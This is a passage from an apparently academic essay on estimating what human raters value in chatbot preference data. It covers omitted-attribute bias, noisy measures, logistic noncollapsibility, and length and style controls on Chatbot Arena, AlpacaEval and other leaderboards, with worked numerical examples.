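Cropper, Deck and colleagues (1993), in *Valuing Product Attributes Using Single Market Data*, simulated a housing market so that they could compare each method's estimates with the true valuations. They gave 200 artificial households known tastes and had them bid for houses whose attributes came from real sales in and around Baltimore. When the researchers measured every attribute, the best hedonic equation missed the true marginal valuations by 12% on average, and the discrete-choice model by 7%. When they left some attributes out or replaced them with proxies,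 such as using the number of rooms in place of floor space, both methods were off by about 61%.

For larger changes in an attribute, the discrete-choice model did better. Its errors averaged 4 to 6%, against 8 to 66% for the hedonic method, depending on the form of the price equation. But the discrete-choice model had the correct formula for utility. When Cropper and colleagues gave it a weighted sum of the attributes instead, its error in marginal valuations rose from 7% to 52%, even with no attributes missing. This is a concern for regressions of preference labels on features, because the basic version also uses a weighted sum. The size of the error depends on the tastes built into the simulation, so it may not be as large for chatbots.

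### Predicting prices from discovered attributes

Bajari and colleagues' version of hedonic regression avoids most of these difficulties. They wanted to measure inflation in the clothes that Amazon sells without paying experts to record sleeve lengths and fabrics. Neural networks turn each product's description and photographs into a long list of numbers. Another network condenses that list into a shorter one, whose weighted sum predicts the product's price in each period. This closely resembles the last section's method, in which features from a sparse autoencoder predict choices, except that here nobody needs to name the features.

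The predictions account for 80 to 90% of the variation in prices among products held back from training. The researchers can use them to estimate what last year's dress would cost this year, even if Amazon no longer sells it. Clothing prices fell by about 1% a year between 2013 and 2017 according to their preferred index, compared with about 3% according to an index restricted to products on sale in both of the periods it compares.

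Bajari and colleagues call hedonic modelling "fundamentally a prediction problem", which is reasonable for a price index because the index prices the same bundle at two dates. If silk dresses also tend to have better stitching and the network's prediction uses only the silk, the predicted price can still be right as long as silk and stitching keep occurring together. They make no claim about how much shoppers would pay for the stitching alone, and an R² of 90% wouldn't support one.

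### Which of these problems do preference pairs share?

The problem of unobserved quality applies fully to preference data. An analyst with no measure of accuracy is in the same position as Cropper and colleagues when they removed some of the attributes, and using word count as a proxy for thoroughness is much like using room count as a proxy for floor space. The lesson about schools also applies. If a developer randomly assigns an instruction to write longer answers, to see how raters react to length, the model is likely to add examples, caveats and perhaps mistakes as well, so the instruction changes several attributes of the answer at once.

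The attributes of a response are also as hard to separate as those of a house, and in one respect raters' choices contain less information than buyers' choices. Rosen assumes that a good comes in so many varieties that a buyer who wants slightly cleaner air can find a house that has it, so the chosen house shows the buyer's marginal valuation. A rater has only two options, so the size of the weight on an attribute has to be estimated from many choices.

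Estimates from preference data also hold only near the attribute levels that were on offer, though for a different reason. Buyer A's valuation is known only near z = 2 because A chose to live there. A weight on length is reliable only for the lengths that the dataset's builders happened to generate. If nearly all responses have between 200 and 400 words, the weight is a poor guide to how raters would judge 50 words or 2,000. Rosen's bid curves flatten as the amount of an attribute grows. Extra words presumably also add less and less value and eventually reduce it, which a single weight can't reflect.

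The circularity that Brown describes doesn't arise in the basic regression, because the dependent variable is a person's choice, not a slope that the analyst calculated from the attributes. It could return in another form if the analyst replaced the raters' labels with a reward model's scores and regressed those on features. The analyst would then learn about the reward model and not necessarily about the raters.

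Preference pairs have no market equilibrium. *Hedonics and Sorting* (Murphy, 2025) gives two reasons for optimism about learning demand from hedonic prices. Demand helps determine prices, and individual buyers take prices as fixed and choose what suits them best. Raters face no prices, so an analyst of preference pairs can't appeal to either reason, but the analyst also avoids the complications of markets. Rohlfs and colleagues describe how oil jobs and annual cash payments to residents made Alaska a more attractive place to live. Rents rose, people moved in, and rents fell back to their earlier trend, so comparing 1980 with 1990 would have suggested that the jobs and payments were worth little. By contrast, if all chatbots become more accurate, pairs that differ in accuracy become rarer, but a rater who gets such a pair can care about accuracy as much as before.

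Raters don't choose which responses they see, which removes much of the problem that Bartik and Epple raised. A housebuyer who loves clean air ends up with a lot of it, whereas a rater who loves brevity gets short and long answers like everyone else, provided that the dataset's builders assign pairs without regard to who will judge them. The problem can return when raters write their own prompts, as visitors to Chatbot Arena do, because people who enjoy detail may ask questions that call for detailed answers. Raters' tastes are then correlated with the attributes of the responses they see.

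### A weight has no currency

Preference data lacks the unit of value that prices give housing data. Dividing the coefficient on air quality by the coefficient on price gives the value of air quality in dollars. A regression on preference pairs has no price coefficient to divide by, and its weights measure the size of each attribute's effect relative to the randomness in raters' choices. If raters hurry and their choices become twice as noisy, every weight halves, even though the raters value the same things as before.

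Ratios between weights don't have this defect. If accuracy has a weight of 2 and every extra hundred words has a weight of 0.2, being accurate is worth as much as 1,000 extra words. Length is an odd unit, however, because most readers eventually want fewer words, and any bias in its weight would distort every value expressed in it.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that the missing unit matters for training. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and another has slightly better style on two. Counting wins favours the second model. They prove that no training algorithm given only the choices can always find the model its developer would prefer. Suppose two developers agree about which response is better on every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter more. Their labels would be identical but they would want different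 models, so an algorithm given those labels could not give both developers the model they want.

Whitfill and Slocum also object to inferring the strength of a preference from choice rates, as the Bradley-Terry model does. Almost everyone would choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and almost everyone would choose sound medical advice over dangerous advice. The choice rates are nearly equal, so the model gives the two improvements about equal weight. Most datasets also have only one label per pair, so analysts can't observe a pair's choice rate.

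Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask labellers how much money they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. Five labellers gave more than 25,000 of these judgements for pairs from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's data. They reported that this took 6 to 10% longer than choosing. Whitfill and Slocum then trained models so that differences in score matched the amounts. As a small test, they asked labellers to choose between two models that differed on three prompts. Training on the amounts favoured the labeller's preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%.

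In full-scale training, the gains were smaller and came with a trade-off. The two methods picked the preferred response about equally often, at 51.6% for amounts and 51.1% for choices. When Whitfill and Slocum weighted each pair by the stated amount, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. Training on amounts did worse on pairs that differed in style, at 55.6% against 66.7%, which is desirable if labellers consider style less important.

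The labellers never paid anything, and Whitfill and Slocum acknowledge that real payments would be ideal. They also divide each labeller's amounts by that labeller's standard deviation to make labellers comparable, so the results are no longer in dollars. One of their examples shows why it is important to look at the pairs behind the numbers. A labeller put a high value on an explanation of data structures over a response that consisted only of "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message. The labeller may have been valuing the absence of a data-processing fault.

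The larger limitation for interpreting weights is that each amount, like a label, applies to a whole response. To divide it among the attributes, an analyst would regress the amounts on features of the responses. This is a hedonic regression with stated prices instead of market prices, and it goes wrong in the same way if accuracy isn't among the features.

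## What happens to the estimates when an attribute is left out or badly measured?

When a regression leaves out accuracy, the weights on the remaining attributes change, and a short formula gives the size of the change. Suppose that two attributes determine how much better a rater finds response A than response B:

score = w_L · length + w_A · accuracy.

Both attributes are differences between A and B, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. An analyst who has only word counts regresses the score on length. When the length difference grows by one unit, accuracy also changes on average, by an amount d. The score therefore rises by w_L because of the length and by w_A · d because of the accuracy that comes with it:

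estimated weight on length = w_L + w_A · d.

The second term is the omitted-attribute bias. With both attributes standardised, d is simply their correlation.

Suppose the true weights are 1.0 for accuracy and 0.2 for length, and the two attributes have a correlation of 0.6. If accuracy is left out, the estimated weight for length is 0.2 + 1.0 × 0.6 = 0.8, four times its true weight. If the correlation is −0.6, perhaps because the weaker model pads its answers, the estimate is −0.4, and the analyst concludes that raters dislike length when they slightly like it. More pairs don't help, because sample size doesn't appear in the formula.

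The estimate for the less important attribute is distorted more. A regression on accuracy alone gives 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 1.12, only 12% too high.

If the regression omits several attributes, their biases add up and may cancel, so adding one of those attributes can make an estimate worse. Suppose raters also dislike repetition, with a weight of −1.0, and repetition has a correlation of 0.5 with length and none with accuracy. A regression on length alone now gives length a weight of 0.2 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.3, close to the true 0.2. If the analyst adds accuracy, the weight on length moves to about −0.58.

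### Random assignment of texts doesn't randomise their attributes

Political scientists face the same problem when they study how voters react to a message. In *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, Fong and Grimmer use the term latent treatment for an attribute that a researcher can change only by rewriting the text. They show that randomly assigning texts to readers isn't enough to measure the attribute's effect. Random assignment makes the readers of negative campaign advertisements similar to the readers of other advertisements, but the advertisements may still differ in ways other than negativity.

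In one paper's invented example, negative advertisements and the ones they are compared with also differ in how often they focus on policy, which itself affects turnout. Negative advertising lowers turnout by 8 percentage points, but comparing the two groups' averages gives 10.7. Preference data has the same problem. Assigning pairs to raters at random balances differences between raters, but it doesn't separate accuracy from length when the accurate responses are also the long ones.

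Fong and Grimmer prove that the simple comparison is right if the omitted attributes are independent of the measured one (d = 0 in the formula) or have no effect on the response (w_A = 0).

They also have a real case in which the formula can be checked. Members of the public had rated Donald Trump's tweets on a scale from −200 to 200, and an algorithm had found five recurring features in the tweets. Among Republicans, tweets attacking the media or Hillary Clinton scored 18.9 points lower. These tweets were also 27 percentage points less likely to be positive in tone. When Fong and Grimmer added tone to the regression, it got a weight of 13.5 and the weight on attacks shrank to −15.3. The formula gives −15.3 + 13.5 × (−0.27) = −18.9, as it should. (For Democrats they report a change from −45.2 to −33.8. The formula gives −40.2 for the first figure, so one of the published numbers is probably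 a misprint.)

Fong and Grimmer argue that research on texts has one advantage over other observational research, because every omitted attribute is in the text. A researcher who thinks of a new attribute can go back and measure it if the texts vary enough. This also holds for preference datasets, although measuring whether a long answer is accurate takes much more work than measuring its tone with a dictionary.

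### A noisy measure removes only part of the bias

Suppose the analyst does add accuracy, using scores from a language model. The reliability of these scores is the share of their variance that comes from accuracy itself. The rest is random error, so at a reliability of 0.5, half of the variance is noise.

One might expect this to halve the bias, but it does less. Length already accounts for 36% of the variance in accuracy (0.6 squared), so among pairs with the same length difference only 0.64 of it remains. The noise still has a variance of 1. Of the variation left in the scores, then, 0.64 / 1.64 = 39% is accuracy. The regression gives accuracy 39% of its true weight, and the missing 61% acts like an omitted attribute:

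weight on accuracy = 1.0 × 0.39 = 0.39

weight on length = 0.2 + 0.61 × 0.6 ≈ 0.57.

The estimate of 0.39 is per standard deviation of true accuracy. Analysts usually rescale the noisy scores to a standard deviation of 1, which changes the estimate to 0.55. Length and accuracy then look equally important, though raters care five times as much about accuracy.

| Reliability of the accuracy scores | Weight on length | Weight on accuracy |
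|---|---|---|
| 0 (same as leaving accuracy out) | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The more strongly the attributes are correlated, the more reliable the measure has to be. With a correlation of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.8, the estimated weight on length is 0.71.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulate 120 summer days on which heat drives both ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. Sales and deaths correlate at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduces the correlation to about zero, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which have a reliability of 0.4, reduces it only to 0.33, which is still highly significant. The analysis with the ratings showed a link between ice cream sales and drowning in 92% of 10,000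 repetitions.

Larger samples make such false findings more common because the leftover association is easier to detect. With 30,000 observations, correlations of only 0.2 and a reliability of 0.8, a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time gives one 25% of the time. At a reliability of 0.4, the rate is 76%. Preference datasets are often this large, so a feature that stays significant after the analyst adds controls may still have no effect of its own.

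We can estimate the reliability of features scored by language models from how often two models agree. When Clifford and colleagues had two language models apply the same principles to the same pairs, the models' votes matched about 72% of the time. If the votes split evenly between A and B, their correlation is 0.44. This is also the reliability of each model's votes if the two models are equally accurate and make independent mistakes. Language models probably share some mistakes, which would make the true reliability lower.

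A judge's mistakes can also be systematic. If a judge scores accuracy perfectly except that it adds half a point for each unit of length, an analyst who controls for its scores will overcorrect, estimating length's weight as −0.3 when the true weight is 0.2.

An autoencoder feature, by contrast, has an exact value, but its name describes it only loosely. In Movva and colleagues' test, a name passes if a language model's judgements based on it correlate with the feature at about 0.18 or higher. Even if a feature had a correlation of 0.5 with the attribute in its name, its reliability as a measure of that attribute would be only 0.25 (0.5 squared). Controlling for accuracy with such a feature would lower the weight on length only from 0.80 to 0.69, so including a named feature may do little to control for the attribute it names. Movva and colleagues checked in two ways whether refusals explain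 the votes against responses that avoid sexual content. Removing the 8.8% of pairs with an explicit refusal was therefore a stronger check than adding the refusal feature to the regression.

Noise also weakens the argument that two features must be distinct because both stay significant when fitted together. If two features measure the same attribute, each with a reliability of 0.5, and that attribute has a weight of 1.0, the regression gives each feature a weight of 0.33. With enough pairs, both weights are significant even though there is only one attribute. Movva and colleagues used joint significance as evidence that their features weren't redundant with those from Inverse Constitutional AI, but the two sets could still be noisy measures of the same attributes.

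An analyst who knows the reliability of a measure can correct for its noise. In the example, subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the accuracy scores before solving for the weights recovers the original weights of 0.2 and 1.0 exactly. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which make this correction as part of the estimation. If the reliability is unknown, the analyst can try a range of values and see at which ones the conclusion changes.

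### Logistic weights shrink even without a correlation

These calculations assume the analyst can see the score, but preference data contains only choices. In a logistic regression fitted to those choices, leaving out an attribute changes the weights on the other attributes even if it is unrelated to them.

Suppose the invented raters from earlier, who give accuracy a weight of 2, also give warmth a weight of 1. In each pair, one response is accurate and one is warm, and the warm response is the accurate one half the time. The warm response wins 95% of the time when it is accurate and 27% of the time when it isn't. Overall it wins 61% of the time, so a regression on warmth alone gives it a weight of 0.45 instead of 1. The estimate is too low even though nothing confounds warmth, because accuracy decides most of the choices and its effect looks like inconsistency in the raters to an analyst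 who can't see it.

The shrinkage is milder if many pairs are close in accuracy. When the accuracy difference follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a weight of 1.0 on the other attribute shrinks to roughly 0.65. Schuster, Twisk and colleagues (2021) explain the cause in *Noncollapsibility and its role in quantifying confounding bias in logistic regression*. Logistic regression fixes the unexplained variance at 3.29. Omitting accuracy adds 2² = 4, which raises the variance to 7.29, and the model shrinks all its weights to bring it back to 3.29. Dividing 1.0 by the square root of 7.29 / 3.29 gives 0.67, close to the more exact 0.65.

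Statisticians call this noncollapsibility. It does not depend on sample size or result from poor design, and *Making apples from oranges*, a paper on medical statistics, points out that it occurs even in an ideal randomised trial. In its example, a treatment multiplies the odds of an outcome by 10 among patients who are alike in one other characteristic, but by only about 1.6 in the trial as a whole.

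When an analyst adds a control, the change in a weight combines the bias removed with the effect of rescaling. Schuster and colleagues warn against treating the whole change as bias, as analysts often do. Suppose an attribute has a true weight of 1.0 and a correlation of 0.25 with an omitted attribute whose weight is 2. The bias raises the estimate to 1.5, and the rescaling shrinks it back to about 1.0. When the analyst adds the omitted attribute, the weight hardly changes, so leaving it out appears to have caused no bias. For the same reason, weights from a regression with one control aren't comparable with weights from a regression with twenty.

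Differences in win rate avoid this problem. The warm response wins 61% of the time and loses 39%, a difference of 22 points. A regression that includes accuracy gives the same 22 points, averaged over the pairs, even though the weight on warmth rises from 0.45 to 1. Movva and colleagues therefore made a good choice in reporting win rates, but omitted-attribute bias distorts win rates as much as it distorts weights.

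### Attributes that nearly always go together

Including both attributes in the regression removes the bias, but the estimates may be too imprecise to use. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar require latent positivity, meaning that every combination of attributes must have some chance of occurring. No amount of data can separate the effects of two perfectly correlated attributes. When the correlation is strong but imperfect, the weights are identified in principle, but the analyst needs a great many pairs to estimate them precisely.

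The number of pairs needed depends on the standard error of each weight, which grows in proportion to 1 / √(1 − r²), where r is the attribute's correlation with the others. With 10,000 pairs and nearly even choices, the standard error is about 0.02 for an attribute unrelated to the others. It rises to 0.025 at r = 0.6, which hardly matters, but to 0.064 at r = 0.95 and 0.14 at r = 0.99. At r = 0.99, a true weight of 0.2 would have a 95% interval from about −0.08 to 0.48, and restoring the original precision would take 50 times as many pairs.

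The estimated sum of the two weights remains precise, with a standard error of about 0.02 even at r = 0.99. The data shows how much raters like the two attributes together but gives little information about how much they like each one. Dropping one attribute makes the estimate for the other look precise again, but only because that estimate now includes the dropped attribute's weight as bias.

### Discovered features may not include what matters

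Omitted attributes can bias the estimates even when an automatic method finds 32 features. According to *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2018), whatever else in the text affects the response must be uncorrelated with the features found. Finding more features makes this condition more plausible but can't establish it, because the condition concerns what the method missed.

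The autoencoder features probably don't meet this condition on HH-RLHF. They recover only 30% of the reward model's gain over guessing, and at least some of what they miss is likely related to them.

The 93% recovered in Arena is limited evidence that the features include every important attribute, because it is measured against a reward model of only 3 billion parameters. A model of that size may be unable to tell whether a claim about tax law is correct, while a rater who is an accountant can. If neither the features nor the reward model captures accuracy, they will predict about equally well even if accuracy affects raters' choices.

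Controlling for everything by putting the whole embedding into the regression runs into the problem of overlap. The autoencoder computes each feature from the embedding difference, so two pairs with the same embedding difference always have the same value of the feature.

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, describe a milder form of this as a trade-off between fidelity and overlap. A richer description of the rest of the text predicts readers' responses better, but it also predicts the attribute better, which leaves fewer comparable texts with and without the attribute. In one test, they used Reddit posts to estimate whether people lost more weight on one drug than on another, and compared the result with a clinical trial. Compressing two of the text embeddings to 200 dimensions moved the estimates from outside the trial's confidence interval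 to inside it. But every estimate's own interval was wide enough to include both zero and the trial's result.

### How large could the bias be?

An analyst who can't measure an omitted attribute can still ask how strong it would have to be to overturn the result. *Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) proves that a judgement about the explanatory power of the omitted variables is enough to bound the bias. Lin and colleagues adapt this to text.

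What they want to estimate is the isolated effect of an attribute: the average difference it makes when the rest of the text has the same distribution with and without it. They fit one model that predicts the reader's response and another that predicts, from the rest of the text, whether the attribute is present. The second model supplies weights, so that texts in which the attribute was unexpectedly present or absent count for more. If the analyst has left something out, the error is at most

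σ · ν · C_Y · C_D.

Here σ² is the average squared error in predicting the response, and ν² is the average squared weight, which grows as overlap gets worse. The analyst has to supply the other two numbers. C_Y² is the share of the remaining variation in responses that the omitted attributes would explain, and C_D² is the proportion by which including them would increase ν².

In the bullet-point example, raters care only about accuracy, yet the response with bullet points wins 73% of the time and loses 27%. Bullet points therefore appear to have an effect of 46 points, though their true effect is zero.

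- The variance left after predicting votes from bullet points is 0.73 × 0.27 ≈ 0.198, so σ ≈ 0.445.
- Response A has the bullet points in half of the pairs, so every pair has a weight of 1 / 0.5 = 2, and ν = 2.
- Accuracy would explain 47% of the remaining variance, so C_Y ≈ 0.685.
- Bullet points and accuracy coincide in 80% of pairs. Including accuracy would raise ν² from 4 to 6.25, an increase of 56%, so C_D = 0.75.

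The product is 0.445 × 2 × 0.685 × 0.75 ≈ 0.46, so the true effect could lie anywhere from 0 to 91 points. This range just includes the right answer, which is zero. An analyst who guessed that accuracy was half as strong on both counts would have got a range of about 34 to 57 points and wrongly ruled out zero.

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how far to trust the 19 points that Movva and colleagues report for Markdown formatting in Arena. With σ at about 0.49 and ν at 2 or more, the limit is about 0.98 · C_Y · C_D, so the effect could be zero only if C_Y · C_D reached about 0.19, which Lin and colleagues call the robustness value. An omitted attribute would reach it by explaining 19% of the remaining variation in votes and occurring in the more heavily formatted response in about 70% of pairs. Explaining 19% is a lot, given that the reward model's AUC of 0.716 on Arena corresponds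 to explaining roughly 14% of the variation with everything it can detect.

Halving the effect takes much less. An attribute that explained 10% of the variation and went with formatting in 65% of pairs could account for half of the 19 points. Such an attribute seems quite possible, since stronger models may well both format more and answer better. We can be fairly safe in concluding that Arena's voters like formatting, but the 19-point estimate is less certain.

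To choose plausible values, Lin and colleagues leave out attributes they measured and see how much explanatory power is lost. In the weight-loss data, dropping the exercise or healing category moved the lower limit closer to zero, but not to it. An analyst of preference data could do the same with refusals or length. The comparison is only useful if the unmeasured attributes are no stronger than the measured ones, which is doubtful when the missing attribute is accuracy.

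The limit covers only the error from omitted attributes, so sampling error must be added to it. It also assumes that raters didn't select the texts they judged. Lin and colleagues treat the attribute under study as measured without error and leave measurement error to future work, but this assumption is plainly false for features scored by language models.

### Regressions with one feature at a time

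Movva and colleagues' regressions control only for length, so each of Arena's 22 weights also includes contributions from the other 21 features and from everything the autoencoder missed. Each contribution is the other attribute's true weight multiplied by the slope from regressing that attribute on the feature, among pairs with the same length difference. For example, the 34-point penalty for sustainability in Community Alignment may come almost entirely from raters' dislike of irrelevant answers.

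When weights are estimated one feature at a time, the errors are larger for weak attributes than for strong ones, because a weak attribute's estimate includes much of the effect of any strong attribute it tends to occur with, as with accuracy and length. The feature at the top of the ranking is therefore more likely to matter in its own right than one in the middle, which may be there only because it tends to occur with the top one.

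Fitting all features together removes the part of the bias in each feature's weight that comes from the other features, to the extent that those are well measured. It is also feasible, since 47 of 50 features were still significant when Movva and colleagues put the ten strongest features of each dataset into one regression. But a count of significant features doesn't show how much their weights changed, which one needs to know to assess a claim such as "formatting is worth 19 points". Reporting the weights from separate and joint fits side by side, as differences in win rate, would show which weights depend on the other features included.

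## Should length and formatting be held constant?

Movva and colleagues control for word count, so their 31-point penalty for refusals in Arena is relative to equally long responses that comply. Most refusals are short, though, and users may dislike them partly because they contain so little. Holding length constant excludes that part of the dislike. Whether to exclude it depends on why responses differ in length, which an analyst can't learn from the votes alone.

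### Length as a confounder and as a mediator

Suppose an analyst wants to know how much raters value accuracy. Stronger models write answers that are both more accurate and longer, and raters respond to both attributes. In a causal diagram, arrows run from the model to accuracy and length, and from each of these to the rater's choice. No arrow connects accuracy and length, because correcting a date doesn't add words. Length is then a confounder, because it affects the choice and varies with accuracy without being a result of it. Leaving length out biases the estimated weight on accuracy (omitted-attribute bias), and holding length constant removes that bias.

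Now suppose the analyst wants to know how much raters value thoroughness. A thorough response covers more points and explains them, which takes more words. Thoroughness therefore affects the rater's choice both directly and through length, which makes length a mediator. If thoroughness adds 1.0 to a response's score, 0.6 through the longer explanation and 0.4 through a better choice of points, a regression that holds length constant gives thoroughness a weight of 0.4 instead of 1.0. If readers find long answers tiring, holding length constant can instead overstate the value of thoroughness, because it removes a drawback that every thorough answer has in practice.

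When raters value thoroughness with everything else held fixed, "everything else" can't include length, because nobody can explain more without writing more. An analyst should therefore control for length when estimating the value of accuracy but not when estimating the value of thoroughness, even if the dataset is the same.

### Style control in Chatbot Arena

The best-known adjustment of this kind ranks models instead of weighting attributes. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four style features to the Bradley-Terry regression behind Arena's leaderboard:

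log [P(A) / P(B)] = β_A − β_B + γ₁ · z₁ + γ₂ · z₂ + γ₃ · z₃ + γ₄ · z₄.

Each model has its own coefficient β, which becomes its score. The z terms describe how the two answers differ in length (in tokens, which are words or pieces of words) and in the numbers of Markdown lists, headers and bold elements. Each term is the difference divided by the sum, (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B), and then standardised. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative to the total. Before standardisation, 20 extra tokens give 0.33 when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens, but 0.02 when they have 500 and 520.

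The original version of the post, LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, includes the estimated style coefficients (LMSYS is the research group that ran Arena at the time):

| Features controlled | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and Markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length affects preferences much more than Markdown formatting does. Being one standard deviation longer raises a response's chance of being preferred from 50% to about 56%, while a one-standard-deviation difference in any of the Markdown features changes that chance by less than one percentage point. Leaving length out of the regression more than triples the coefficient on lists, because answers with more lists also tend to be longer.

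With all four features controlled, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. (Li and colleagues write that Llama 3.1 405B also rose substantially, but it stays 6th in their overall table.) Some models' ranks depend a good deal on which features are controlled. Claude 3 Opus, for example, came 14th with only length controlled and 8th with only Markdown controlled.

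Li and colleagues call length a confounder and add that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation. In the usual sense, a confounder of a model's effect must influence which model answers. Length can't do this, because the site chooses the models before either responds. For a ranking of models, length is a mediator. The ordinary Arena score already measures the whole effect of swapping one model for another, given Arena's prompts and voters. Style control tries to isolate the part of that effect that doesn't pass through length and Markdown.

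Controlling for style with a regression works only if no factor left out of the regression affects both an answer's style and its chance of winning. Li and colleagues doubt that this holds, giving the example of a reasoning question where a step-by-step explanation makes the answer both longer and better.

Suppose model A leads model B by 0.6 in score, so it wins about 65% of the time, and its answers average 200 words more. Across votes on these two models, each extra hundred words is associated with a 0.3 higher score. Style control subtracts 2 × 0.3 from A's lead, which leaves a tie. If voters simply like long answers, the tie is correct. But the same votes and word counts could arise if voters are indifferent to length and each extra hundred words contains one more useful point, worth 0.3. In that case A really is better, and style control has removed its entire advantage.

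### Adding tone and emoji

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) extended the method to the number of emoji and the tone of the answer. A language model classified tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. With both included, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. Arena reports that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%.

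Very negative answers also did well, beating negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54%. Chen and colleagues suspect that these come from users who ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. If so, the user requested the tone, and controlling for it could remove credit for following the request. This was hard to detect because the classifier was instructed to ignore the user's messages. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that unobserved confounders may remain, such as a link between positive tone and answer quality.

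### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval, which appeared earlier as a source of human comparisons, is also an automated benchmark. GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, ask what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. For model m, baseline b and instruction x, they fit

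log-odds that m wins = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ_m · tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · d_x.

The θ terms stand for the models' general strength and d_x for the difficulty of the instruction. The ψ terms let difficulty affect the two models differently. The tanh function levels off, so increasing an already large difference in length has little further effect. Unlike in Arena, each model has its own length coefficient φ_m. The researchers then set the length term to zero and average the predicted win probabilities over the instructions.

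They call length an "undesirable mediator", which is more accurate than "confounder", a term they also use. They acknowledge that equal length is a simplifying assumption about which comparison people want.

The adjustment makes the benchmark much harder to game with longer answers. With prompts asking it to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, the baseline model's ordinary win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled win rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%.

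But the adjustment created a new way to cheat. One test cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, sparing only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The ordinary win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%, because the truncated answers were short as well as bad and the regression attributed their losses to shortness. Penalising large values of φ_m brought the rate down to 12.2%. This is an extreme case of length as a mediator. The answers lost because most of their content was missing, and the length control treated much of that loss as bias.

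### Does agreement with Arena validate the adjustment?

Length control raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. This is weaker support for the causal reading than it looks, because the comparison covers only 38 models and the bootstrap p-value for the improvement is 0.07. Two cruder corrections also helped. Dividing the win rate by a function of the average length difference raised the correlation to 0.96, and averaging separately over longer and shorter answers raised it to 0.95.

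The larger problem is that the Arena ranking Dubois and colleagues used as their standard of comparison reflected whatever preference for length its voters had. Li and colleagues started adjusting Arena for length a few months later. A score that correctly removes the effect of length need not match a ranking that still includes it. The higher correlation shows that the adjusted benchmark predicts Arena's ranking better, probably because GPT-4 Turbo rewarded length more than Arena's voters did or because developers had tuned their models to the benchmark. Neither explanation requires the adjusted score to be the true effect at equal length.

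A similar check on human votes gave less encouraging results. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) compared rankings based on about 137,000 French-language votes from Compar:IA, an arena backed by the French government, with seven capability benchmarks. Controlling for formatting lowered the rank correlation on all seven, though every confidence interval included zero. On the broadest benchmark, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the correlation was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 with formatting controlled, and 0.635 with length and language features controlled as well.

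Removing a real bias could also lower the correlation, so a lower correlation doesn't prove that the controls removed quality. If stronger models format more, formatting helps predict capability even when voters like it for no good reason.

### Controls on leaderboards in 2026

Style control is now the normal way to present a chatbot ranking. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025. However, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the site returned to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model for its search leaderboard in August 2025, because style affected votes differently there. In May 2026, Arena added two more terms to the regression after it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. One corrects for voters' tendency to favour the answer on the left, and the other for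 an advantage of models made by the same company as the model used earlier in the chat. Correcting for position is easy to justify, because being on the left doesn't make an answer better.

Compar:IA also applies style control by default. On 27 July 2026, switching it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Zilinskas and colleagues note that the adjusted ranking looks more plausible to anyone who already expected GPT-5.3 to lead, so its plausibility isn't independent evidence for the adjustment.

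Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) ranks models by votes that users cast during their normal conversations. It controls for differences in token count, number of Markdown elements and loading time. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the competing answer won 20% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. With all three controls, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 1st to 4th.

Loading time shows how a nuisance can turn into a mediator. Users preferred slower answers, and Scale AI suspects that they took the wait as a sign of careful thought. But some models are slow because they reason before answering, and reasoning can improve the answer. When Scale AI controlled for loading time alone, the version of Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking fell from 2nd to 7th. If thinking made its answers better, the control removed some of the benefit. (This benefit may have been small, since thinking helped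 mainly on difficult prompts, which were uncommon.)

*MedArena* (2026), an arena for clinicians, goes further and includes citations among its stylistic controls, alongside length, headers, lists and bold text. In a medical answer, a citation lets the reader check a claim about a drug or a dose, so I think a clinician who prefers the answer with a source is responding to substance rather than style.

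### What a style-controlled score estimates

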